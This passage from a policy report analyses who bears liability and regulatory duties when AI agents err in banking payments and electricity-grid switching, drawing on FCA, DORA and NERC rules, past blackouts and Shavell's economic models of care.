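The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), an independent report by the UK Treasury's AI "champions", asks regulators to explain how the senior managers rules apply to common uses of agents, but does not propose a test of its own. Freshfields infers that managers will need to understand AI well enough to judge its risks before they can claim to have taken reasonable steps. The plan suggests a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors would certify suppliers' models, so that each bank would not have to repeat the same basic checks. A certificate would be useful evidence for a manager, but the plan says that each firm would remain responsible for how it uses the model.

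In December 2025, the FCA said it would use the senior managers rules to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). It issued guidance in October 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, some from firms that tested AI with the regulator. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which includes analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability among its three main subjects and predicts that supervisors will scrutinise firms' use of AI more closely. The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

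Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Others expect enforcement soon, because the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Both could be right, in which case managers might learn what counts as "reasonable" when the regulator fines someone else.

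The FCA became more specific about agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a webpage it published in late November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls will work in real time and under stress. A manager who relied entirely on a supplier's assurances could not show this understanding.

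### A payments agent sends €20m to the wrong accounts

Suppose a bank in the euro area uses an agent to process business customers' payments. The customers supply the right account numbers, but after a change to the model, the agent confuses some of the recipients and sends 4,000 payments, worth €20m in total, to the wrong accounts.

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank that executes a customer's order incorrectly must fully restore the customer's account without undue delay, and the customer does not have to prove that the bank was careless. Businesses that lose trade in a power cut rarely have a comparable statutory right.

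The bank can then try to recover the money, since recipients generally have no right to keep a mistaken payment, but this can take years. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost $900m of its own money to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. Some refused to return about $500m, and a trial court let them keep it. Citibank won on appeal in September 2022.

If our bank recovers €17m from the recipients, it still loses €3m. If its contract caps the integrator's liability at €1.0m, as the distributor's does, the integrator pays €1.0m and the bank bears the remaining €2m.

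The bank must also report the event. DORA's reporting duties cover any unplanned event that harms a payment service, so the bank cannot avoid reporting by arguing that its computers never failed, as the distributor might under NIS2. An incident that affects a critical service is "major" if it crosses two of six thresholds. One is a cost of more than €100,000, before subtracting any money recovered, and complaints from many customers would probably meet another. The bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must also tell the affected customers.

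The answers change if a customer's agent makes the mistake, for example if a company's accounting agent gives the bank the wrong account numbers.

| Question | The bank's agent misdirects correct orders | A customer's agent supplies wrong account numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the €20m at first? | The bank | The customer, unless the bank skipped a required check |
| Who must report? | The bank | Probably nobody under DORA, unless the customer is a financial firm |
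| Who can be fined? | The bank and, if national law allows, its responsible directors | The bank, but only if its own controls were inadequate |

In the second case, the bank is not liable for following the account number it received, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not. If a bank fails to do this and the payment goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payment. But companies can opt out of the check when they send payments in batches, and an agent might ignore the warning.

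It is also unsettled whether an agent's instruction counts as its owner's consent. Mills notes that existing payment rules assume human approval. Firms told the adoption plan's contributors that they were unsure about consent and liability. The FCA now asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

Neither the integrator nor the developer appears in the table. DORA's fines apply to them only if the authorities have designated them as critical, and the AI Act does not treat a payments agent as high-risk. In the UK, the refund rules are much the same, but the regulators could also fine the senior manager responsible for payments. US commercial law likewise stops a bank from charging a business customer for a transfer that the bank sent to the wrong recipient.

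### Validating a model that the supplier can change

Financial regulators have long expected a bank to understand its models and to test them before relying on them. Both expectations depend on the model staying the same long enough for the evidence to remain useful. Mills warns that checks at a single point in time do not always work well for general-purpose models, which can drift or behave unexpectedly.

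Explaining the model is the harder expectation to meet. When a traditional credit model rejects someone, the bank can show how much each factor counted, but it cannot do this for a payments agent built on a language model. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that, for the models covered, comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than examining its theory. This is sensible for an agent that moves money, since customers mainly need their payments to arrive. It would be much less acceptable for credit scoring, where the applicant has a right to know why the bank said no.

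Testing is more achievable, but the bank must repeat it after every update. Suppose the bank will tolerate one misdirected payment in 10,000. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent test payments, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, so it needs around 30,000 error-free test payments. Software can simulate that many fairly quickly, which makes repeated testing practical. However, the result is only as reliable as the simulation, and testing ordinary payments would reveal little about how the agent handles the unusual ones that cause the largest losses.

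The bank also has to know when the model changes. Using a fixed version only postpones the problem, because developers eventually retire old versions. DORA's duty to warn of material developments may not be enough, because a supplier might honestly believe that an update that improves the model on average does not qualify. The bank needs a separate clause requiring notice of every model change and enough time to run its tests.

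Monitoring catches some of what the tests miss, but often too late. If the agent handles 50,000 payments a day and an update raises its error rate to one in 1,000, it will make about 50 mistakes on the first day, and complaints may not arrive until the next morning. A separate program could hold any payment whose recipient differs from the one in the customer's order, and stop the agent after, say, €200,000 of such mismatches. The bank would then lose far less than €20m even if its validation had failed completely.

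A bank can meet rules about outcomes, limits and records even when a supplier changes the model behind its agent. But it cannot honestly claim to have validated a model that was changed without its knowledge. If a rule requires that claim, the bank must either keep the agent away from payments or certify a validation it has not done. Regulators would do better to require proof that the limits work, as the Market Access Rule has required of brokers since before Knight's collapse.

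## Energy: who answers when an agent helps run the grid

Grid regulators, like financial ones, hold the licensed company responsible for what its software does. But in the US, the strictest rules cover only the high-voltage network. If the distributor in the wrong-breaker case were in Ohio, it would answer mainly to the state's utility commission. A transmission company running the same agent would have to follow federal standards, and fines for breaking them can exceed $1m a day.

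### How the 2003 blackout made US grid standards mandatory

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the US and Canada lost power. The blackout started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where a software bug froze the control room's alarm system shortly after 2 p.m. The operators did not realise this for more than an hour, during which three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had failed to cut back. Neighbouring companies rang to report problems, but the operators had no alarms on their screens and were slow to believe the callers.

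The alarm system controlled no equipment, but it did damage because people took the lack of alarms to mean all was well. An employee supervising an agent depends on a screen in much the same way.

The industry had operating rules in 2003, but they were voluntary, so nobody could fine FirstEnergy for breaking them. Congress changed that in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now drafts the standards, which bind companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC and six regional bodies check compliance and propose penalties. FERC's staff review those proposals, according to MRO's *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026), and FERC can also bring cases itself.

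The maximum penalty is roughly $1.6m per violation per day. Most companies pay far less, but in 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25m over a 2008 blackout. One of its engineers had switched off protective relays while investigating a faulty switch, and a short circuit that the relays should have isolated disturbed the grid across much of the state. The company would have been in the same position if an agent had switched off the relays.

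### Certified operators and controlled software

FERC notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards specify the results a company must achieve and let it choose the technology. None of NERC's standards bans agents, but several are written on the assumption that a person is in charge. Transmission companies must staff their real-time control desks with system operators who hold a NERC certificate. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an agent cannot hold the job. These companies must also act, or order others to act, whenever the reliability of their area requires it.

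A company therefore cannot leave an agent in charge of an unstaffed control room. It is less clear whether a certified operator may let an agent send switching commands while she watches.

A separate group of Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards covers cybersecurity. Four of them matter most for an agent.

| Standard | What the company must do | The difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
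| CIP-004 | Train people and check their backgrounds before giving them access | An agent with its own login has no background to check |
| CIP-005 | Control electronic access to important systems | A model hosted by its developer runs outside the company's protected network |
| CIP-010 | Authorise and record software changes, and test the riskier ones | The developer may change the model without notice |
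| CIP-013 | Plan for suppliers' security risks when buying systems | The company buys from the integrator and may never deal with the developer |

The supplier standard is weaker than DORA, which requires banks to obtain specific contract terms. A US transmission company must have a plan for supplier risk and follow it, but NERC's auditors do not assess the final contract terms or whether the supplier kept to them. NERC also has no power to fine the integrator or the developer, because section 215 covers only users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid.

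Some specialists want to change the CIP standards to accommodate AI. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the standards since 2013, describes their discussion in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* and strongly disagrees with them. He argues that the grid needs "100% certainty", but nobody can audit a large language model in advance or be sure that a fault in it has been fixed. He therefore thinks the standards should never treat an agent like a vetted employee.

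The first part of that argument is a good reason not to give a model unlimited access. But the grid's human operators have never been completely reliable either, as the Florida blackout showed. Engineers plan the network to survive the loss of any one major component. They could apply the same principle to an agent by allowing it to issue a command only if the network could survive that command being wrong.

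Alrich does not object to a model that advises an authorised person. The CIP standards apply to systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and he reasons that advice alone has no such effect. This is a fair reading of the rules, but it makes less sense as safety policy. If an operator accepts every suggestion within seconds, bad advice will lead them to open a breaker almost as fast as an autonomous agent would.

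Even the four standards in the table apply only to systems that NERC classes as medium or high impact. In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), NERC found that most of the technology operating the US high-voltage grid now falls outside those classes. Much of it is at smaller sites such as solar and wind farms. An agent controlling many of these sites could cause as much trouble as one at a large control centre, but its owner would have far fewer security duties.

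### What NERC and FERC have issued on AI

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI as support for human operators, who keep control and responsibility. The paper is advisory, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking a standard.

The roadmap followed in January 2026. NERC had said it would test the CIP standards against new risks, including AI, but the roadmap's main recommendations concern stronger logins, encryption and faster work on rules for cloud services. The cloud rules may matter most for agents, since many of the models behind them run in data centres the utility does not control. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards that would give companies more flexibility in how they comply when they use cloud and third-party systems.

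In March 2026, FERC approved two sets of changes. The first, Order 919 (FERC, 2026), approved 11 revised CIP standards on virtualization, which lets several software-based computers share the same hardware. The revised standards allow for systems that change more often than the fixed set-ups the old rules assumed. On NERC's timetable, they will take effect in July 2028.

They also contain an exception that utilities might one day try to use for AI. If a company can show that a system cannot do something the standards require, the company can choose an equally effective safeguard instead. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. A utility could argue that a hosted language model is also a black box, though for a different reason, because the utility has no means of recording what changed inside it. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves this exception without anyone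 knowing, so it ordered NERC to set criteria and make companies report when they use it.

The second, Order 918, covers low-impact systems. FERC (2026) approved requirements to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. Two members of the public objected that the requirements set no deadline for companies to respond after detecting an intruder. FERC answered that companies must already have incident response plans, and encouraged NERC to recommend timelines.

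All three new controls target intruders. An agent that misreads a network diagram would pass all three, because it logs in with valid credentials and sends a properly formatted command.

No known NERC standard in force in December 2026 deals specifically with actions an AI system takes on its own. But a transmission company must still keep power flows and voltages within limits, whether a person or an agent does the switching. These limits are NERC's nearest equivalent to the Market Access Rule for brokers, but they mostly describe the state the grid must stay in. NERC has no comparable rule on how to restrict an agent before it sends a command.

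### What European grid operators must do

EU law makes every network operator responsible for running a secure and reliable system in its area. A 2017 regulation sets more detailed duties for transmission operators, who must keep voltage within limits, plan for the loss of any one major component, and put trained and certified employees in charge of real-time operation. Local distributors mostly follow national rules on staffing.

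A 2024 regulation, the network code on cybersecurity, adds to NIS2's requirements for companies whose failure could disturb electricity flows between countries. National authorities identify these companies by the size of the disruption an attack on them could cause. The companies must then assess their risks, apply common security controls, check their suppliers, and report serious cyberattacks within four hours. Authorities are still phasing in much of this.

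The code would probably not apply to the wrong-breaker outage. A distributor that cuts power to 60,000 customers may be too small to affect cross-border flows, and its own agent's mistake is not an attack.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is the best recent example of many controllers, each following its own settings, bringing down a grid together, although AI played no part in it. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel of 49 experts that investigated.

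The problem was excessive voltage. Grid operators limit voltage partly by having generators and other equipment absorb reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada. Another 1,655 MW followed within 20 seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to prevent damage. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this could not stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage.

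The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, gives no single root cause. The panel also declined to allocate responsibility, so the right-hand column below is an inference about who could have changed each factor.

| What the panel found | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| Spain's voltage limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect | The regulator and Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator |
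| Many renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage | Mainly the rule-makers, since Spanish rules largely kept them in that mode |
| Some conventional plants controlled voltage less than the rules required | Plant owners, and the rule-makers who attached no cost to falling short |
| Staff switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand and ran out of time | Red Eléctrica |
| Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid | Plant owners |

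One argument for more automation is that only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and nobody could connect the rest quickly enough. An agent might have connected it in time, but so might a simple relay that reacts to voltage.

The president of Aelec, the association of large utilities, accused Red Eléctrica of running the system with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Synchronous generators are the large spinning machines in gas, hydro and nuclear plants that help steady the grid. Red Eléctrica blamed power plants for not controlling voltage as the rules required. The panel's findings partly support both accounts.

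One speaker told a parliamentary inquiry that companies including Iberdrola had also warned Red Eléctrica of unusual voltages before the blackout, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house. A chart presented there showed a 4.5-fold rise in disconnections of generators and customers between 2021 and 2023. In a negligence case, such evidence would make it harder to call the blackout unforeseeable, even though no European blackout had happened this way before.

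A claimant would still have to connect one firm's failure to the collapse, and most firms could reply that the grid would have collapsed even without their failures. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, has an easier task because it can punish a firm for breaking a rule without proving that this caused the blackout. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the CNMC opened cases in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica and over 19 power plants. More followed, and Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* puts the total at 56, including three for "very serious" offences. The nuclear industry's association said the cases against its members had nothing to do with the blackout. That may well be true, and it shows a limitation of the CNMC's approach, since a fine for breaking a rule does not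 establish who caused the outage.

The cases are also slow. The CNMC expects to close about fifty of them in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). A headline in June put the total possible fines at €558m. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first proposals, which the CNMC was preparing in early December, are for minor infringements, each with a maximum fine of €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) adds that the regulator might reduce some serious cases to minor ones.

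Investigators could at least compare each plant's protection settings with the rules and with what the plant did. This would have been much harder if agents had been running the plants and reacting to one another.

In a separate review of how Red Eléctrica restored supply, the CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process and that some power stations in the plan were unavailable on the day, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). A company that relies on staff to take over from its agent should expect similar problems unless they have practised doing so.

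### Whether customers or shareholders pay

Grid companies are usually monopolies, so a regulator decides how much they may charge. Under the traditional US method,

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + *r* × *A*

where *A* is the value of the company's assets and *r* is the rate of return the regulator permits. If *r* is 7%, a new control system costing €1.0m brings in €70,000 of return in its first year, and customers also repay its cost over time. A €1.0m subscription to a monitoring service earns no return at all. A utility choosing safeguards for an agent may therefore prefer equipment it can own, even if the service would work better. Some states have tried to correct this by letting utilities earn a return on cloud software.

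After an accident, a US regulator normally asks whether the company acted prudently, meaning as a reasonable utility would have, given what the company knew at the time. Customers pay the costs of prudent decisions, even those that turn out badly, and shareholders pay the costs of imprudent ones. Florida's regulator, for example, made Florida Power & Light refund part of what it had charged customers for replacement power after the 2008 blackout. California wildfire claims involving billions of dollars have tested the same principle.

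Regulators generally do not let a company charge customers for a fine. Non-profit grid operators such as the California ISO are an exception because they have no shareholders to pay it. FERC decides case by case whether they may recover a fine from the companies that use the grid, and those companies can pass the cost on to the public.

The decision on prudence can matter more than the fine. Suppose the distributor has 600,000 customers. Its out-of-date diagram leaves it with €2.8m in uninsured repair and compensation costs, and a regulator fines it €1.0m. If the company is allowed to charge customers the €2.8m, they pay less than €5 each and it loses only the fine. If the regulator finds that it was imprudent to let an agent use that diagram, the company loses €3.8m. Even a small fine can lead to a large loss, because the breach behind it is good evidence of imprudence.

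Regulators can also help by approving safety spending in advance. The separate check on switching commands would cost each of those customers 25 cents a year. Local businesses would gain most from it, though the regulator would still have to judge whether the check works.

Many European regulators instead set a company's revenue for several years at a time. A distributor that replaces controllers with an agent then keeps some of the savings until the next review, so it has a reason to switch quickly. To stop companies saving money at the expense of reliability, regulators often add a bonus or penalty based on how long customers go without power. The wrong-breaker outage comes to 18 million customer-minutes, so at an assumed penalty of €0.10 per customer-minute, the distributor would lose €1.8m of revenue. That is a fifth of the €9.0m in lost trade, but the penalty applies without anyone having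 to prove that the distributor was careless.

Customers who lose power in a blackout may also end up paying for better reliability afterward. Since Spain's blackout, Red Eléctrica has kept more gas plants running to steady the voltage, and consumers pay the extra cost through their bills. The CNMC, which is deciding the blackout fines, is also the regulator that sets what Spain's networks may earn from 2026 to 2031. Ara's *The CNMC warns that it may impose multimillion dollar fines* reports that the CNMC's president acknowledged the overlap between the earnings review and the blackout investigation. A slightly lower rate of return over six years could easily cost a network company more than a €600,000 fine.

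### The wrong breaker under US and European rules

Section 215 excludes local distribution, so NERC could not normally fine an Ohio distributor whose agent opened a local breaker by mistake. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover distributors only for certain equipment, such as systems that can automatically cut off at least 300 MW of demand. NERC could, however, fine a transmission company if its agent made the same mistake.

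| Question | US distributor | US transmission company | EU distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates the switching? | The state utility commission | NERC and FERC | National authorities |
| Must a certified operator be on duty? | Only if state rules require it | Yes | Only if national rules require it |
| Must the company report the outage? | Yes | Yes | Yes, under NIS2 |
| Can these regulators fine the integrator? | Generally not | No | Possibly, under NIS2 or later the AI Act |

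The Ohio distributor would have to report the outage even though CIRCIA probably would not apply. The US Department of Energy requires utilities to report any outage that cuts service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more, whatever the cause. The state commission could then investigate, order the distributor to remove the agent's switching permissions, and refuse to let it recover the cost of the damage from customers.

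How much trouble the company was in would depend on the cause. An out-of-date diagram is the easiest failure for a regulator to punish, because keeping records of the network is one of a grid company's basic jobs. If the integrator mislabelled a switch, the regulator would ask why the company had not caught the error in its own tests. If the model drew a bad inference from correct data, the company could argue that it had done everything the rules required. That argument might well succeed in the US, because neither NERC nor most state commissions have said how much testing an agent needs before it may operate a breaker.

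## How liability changes what a firm spends on safety

Without detailed rules on testing, a company decides for itself how much to spend on making an agent safe. That decision depends partly on what an accident would cost the company. Economists have a standard model of this decision, and much of it comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

### The basic model of care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, supposes that a firm spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as the firm spends more, though each extra euro helps less than the one before. If an accident would cost the firm *L*, it chooses *x* to minimise

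*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

The firm stops spending on care when another euro would reduce its expected payments by less than a euro. If *L* equals the whole harm to society, the amount of care that minimizes the firm's total cost is also the best for society.

Strict liability leads to that amount because the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Negligence can lead to the same amount if courts set the standard of reasonable care correctly. A firm that falls short of the standard owes damages, which cost it more on average than it saved. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so it has no reason to go further. (The Hand formula makes the same comparison for one precaution at a time.)

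Under a negligence rule, a judge has to work out both the right level of care and how much care the firm took, whereas under strict liability the judge only has to measure the harm. There is so little accident data on grid agents that both the judge and the firm have to guess at the right level of care, but the firm can usually guess better.

### How much to use the agent

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how often a firm does something risky. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives the example of a driver who always drives carefully. Under negligence, he owes nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so he may go for a drive on a whim even though each trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he goes only if the trip is worth more to him than its expected accident costs.

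For the distributor, the equivalent choice is whether to let an agent switch lines at all. Even with the €150,000 check on the agent's commands, the remaining 2% yearly risk of the outage amounts to an expected loss of €236,000. Suppose that switching by hand carries no such risk, and that the agent saves the distributor €300,000 a year in staff costs. If the check counts as reasonable care, the distributor pays only for the check and an expected €40,000 a year in damage to its own equipment. It gains €110,000 a year, so it uses the agent, but society loses €86,000 a year. If the distributor were strictly liable for the entire loss, it would bear that €86,000 itself and keep its human controllers.

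A court could in principle also find a firm negligent for using an agent too much, but a judge who can decide whether the agent needed a check would struggle to decide how many nights a distributor should have used it.

US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) objects to the second condition in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Switching agents are uncommon now, but if every distributor adopted one, this condition could let their owners escape strict liability just as the total risk was growing.

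A drawback of strict liability is that it weakens victims' incentive to take care. A factory owner who expected full payment for every outage would see little point in buying a backup generator, unless a court could reduce the award for not having one.

### Why the distributor does not buy the check

The €150,000 check lowers the yearly chance of the outage from 5% to 2%, which saves society 3% of the outage's €11.8m cost, or €354,000 a year. But the distributor bears only €2.8m of that cost when its out-of-date diagram causes the outage, so the check saves it only €84,000 a year. Because this is less than the price of the check, the distributor does not buy it.

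A court would probably call the distributor careless for not installing the check, but the threat of that finding is too weak to change its decision. Even if installing the check freed the distributor from the €0.8m it would otherwise owe the resident and the householders, it would still bear the €2.0m of damage to its own equipment, and its saving from the check would rise only to €100,000.

The check is worth buying on the simpler calculation only if the outage costs the distributor at least €5.0m. The table adds the reliability penalty and the fine from the energy examples, and assumes the distributor pays both every time.

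| What the distributor bears | Cost of the outage to it | Yearly saving from the check | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | €11.8m | €354,000 | Yes |
| Its present share | €2.8m | €84,000 | No |
| Its share and a €1.8m reliability penalty | €4.6m | €138,000 | No |
| Its share, the penalty and a €1.0m fine | €5.6m | €168,000 | Yes |
| Nothing, because it can charge its share to customers | €0 | €0 | No |

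The distributor's incentive to spend on prevention depends on how much it has to pay, whoever receives the money. Where courts leave lost trade out of damages, a regulator can therefore make up some of the difference by charging the distributor itself.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states the general result that firms that deploy AI check it too little whenever they bear only a fraction of the social cost of its failures. The distributor bears 24% of that cost. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, so even a distributor that paid for all the harm might check less than would be best for the industry.

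### Firms that cannot pay

Making a firm liable for the whole loss does not help much if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, adds this problem to the model, together with the chance that nobody sues. The firm now minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *h* is the harm, *y* is the firm's assets and *q* is the probability that a victim sues. The firm can lose no more than the smaller of *h* and *y*.

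Suppose a small integrator has €4m in assets, would owe others the full €11.8m if its agent caused the outage, and could build in the same check for €150,000 a year. Under strict liability, it can lose only its €4m, so the check saves it 3% of that, or €120,000, and it leaves the check out. If victims sued only half the time, the saving would drop to €60,000.

A negligence rule works better here. If the check counts as reasonable care, building it removes a 5% chance of losing €4m, an expected loss of €200,000, so the integrator builds it. But an integrator with less than €3m would leave the check out under either rule.

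*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds a "classic judgment-proof problem" among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and short of money. Start-ups that build grid agents could easily have the same problem, although a utility can refuse to buy from a supplier that is too small.

Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, but Shavell warns that it helps only if insurers can observe a firm's precautions and charge less for good ones. Otherwise it protects the firm's remaining assets and leaves the firm with even less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurers can regulate a firm only as far as its liability extends. An insurer that covers the distributor's €2.8m has no more reason than the distributor to protect the bakery's trade.

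### When the developer and the operator must both take care

Preventing an outage may require precautions by more than one firm. Suppose the developer and the distributor could each take a precaution that costs €80,000 a year and lowers the chance of the outage by one percentage point. Each precaution is worth €118,000 to society. If the law made both firms strictly liable and split the damages equally, each precaution would save the firm taking it only €59,000, so neither firm would take one. Giving the developer a larger share would strengthen its incentive but weaken the distributor's.

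Shavell explains that negligence avoids this problem because a firm owes the full damages if it is the only one that failed to take care. If the distributor has taken its precaution and the developer has not, the developer faces the whole €11.8m. At a 4% yearly chance, its expected cost is €472,000 a year, far more than the €80,000 the precaution costs.

This result depends on a court being able to see what the developer did. A judge cannot include an unobservable precaution in the standard of care, so a developer can skip it without being found negligent. Much of a developer's safety work is hard for outsiders to observe, such as how thoroughly its staff investigated odd test results. The distributor can't easily write such work into a contract either.

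In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem in teams whose members cannot see one another's effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises his main result, which is that if the members share a fixed total, no way of dividing it will generally get the best effort from all of them. Possible remedies include monitoring and a penalty that makes the firms' combined payments exceed the loss. If the developer and the distributor each paid €5.9m to the victims and a €5.9m fine to the state, each would save the full €118,000 by taking its precaution. A regulator with the power to fine both firms could arrange this, but a court that only compensates victims cannot.

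Some writers would put more liability on developers. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, argues that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else because they control an agent's design, training data and safety protocols, while users typically lack both expertise and control. This is persuasive for someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong thing, but less so for a distributor, which draws the network diagram and decides which breakers the agent can reach. Shavell also notes that looking for the cheapest avoider makes sense only if either party could prevent the accident alone.

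### Models of the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to one language model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version of the model, only these firms pay for accidents.

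The developer profits from a safer model only by charging higher fees, and bargaining gives it just part of what the extra safety is worth to its customers. It may therefore invest too little, even though the customers would collectively gain by paying it to do more. But the competing firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The finding about competing firms hardly applies to electricity distributors, which are local monopolies. The finding about the developer seems relevant to them, since 100 distributors would all benefit from a safer model but have no easy way to pay for it together.

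In Tsoy's model, bigger fines for accidents increase total safety investment but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. A minimum standard for the developer or its customers never lowers total investment, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by contrast, shows that weak minimum standards can make AI less safe. This could happen if a developer does less safety work because it expects a rule to make its customers make up the difference. Suitable standards for both the developer and the customer avoid the problem and can improve the product's performance. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. The backfiring result may therefore be fragile, but it is still a reason to be wary of weak rules that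 bind only the operator.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the model does not cover a flaw that makes 100 distributors fail together.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) proposes four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. The table applies them to AI agents in infrastructure.

| Test | Agents in infrastructure | What it favours |
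|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | An operator knows its own network, but a regulator can compare incidents at many operators | Liability for local hazards, regulation for flaws in a shared model |
| Can the firm pay for the harm? | A large distributor can pay for one outage, but a small integrator may not be able to | Regulation, especially for small suppliers |
| Could the firm escape a lawsuit? | Businesses usually have no claim for lost trade, and the cause may be impossible to prove | Regulation |
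| Which is cheaper to run? | Lawsuits cost nothing until something goes wrong, but thousands of small claims are expensive | Liability for rare accidents with few victims, regulation for large outages |

The case for regulation is stronger than the case for liability when an AI agent could black out a town. Regulation's main weakness is that regulators cannot study every network, so they have to set one standard for all of them. The same check might be excessive for a line that serves a few holiday cottages and inadequate for one that supplies a hospital.

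Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is often best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, and the threat of liability makes the riskier firms do more. But if liability is so weak that no firm goes beyond the standard, adding it to regulation achieves nothing. Liability is too weak to make the distributor buy the €150,000 check, which would save it only €84,000, but the distributor would still buy an equally effective precaution that cost less than €84,000.

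### How liability could misdirect spending

Critics also worry that firms will spend money on avoiding blame when they should be spending it on preventing accidents.

A firm's cheapest protection against liability may be an employee who approves whatever the agent proposes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading, but early headlines blamed human error. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong medicine and a nurse is blamed for not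 catching it.

In a civil case, the distributor would gain little by blaming its employee, since it is vicariously liable for her carelessness. The integrator and the developer would gain more, since her approval helps them argue that the distributor was at fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly objects that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed, while the designer of the faulty layer behind the error is not. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability so that firms cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to an agent's autonomy. Strict liability would also make a token approver less useful to suppliers if, as under the EU product directive, her mistake did not reduce what they owe an injured person.

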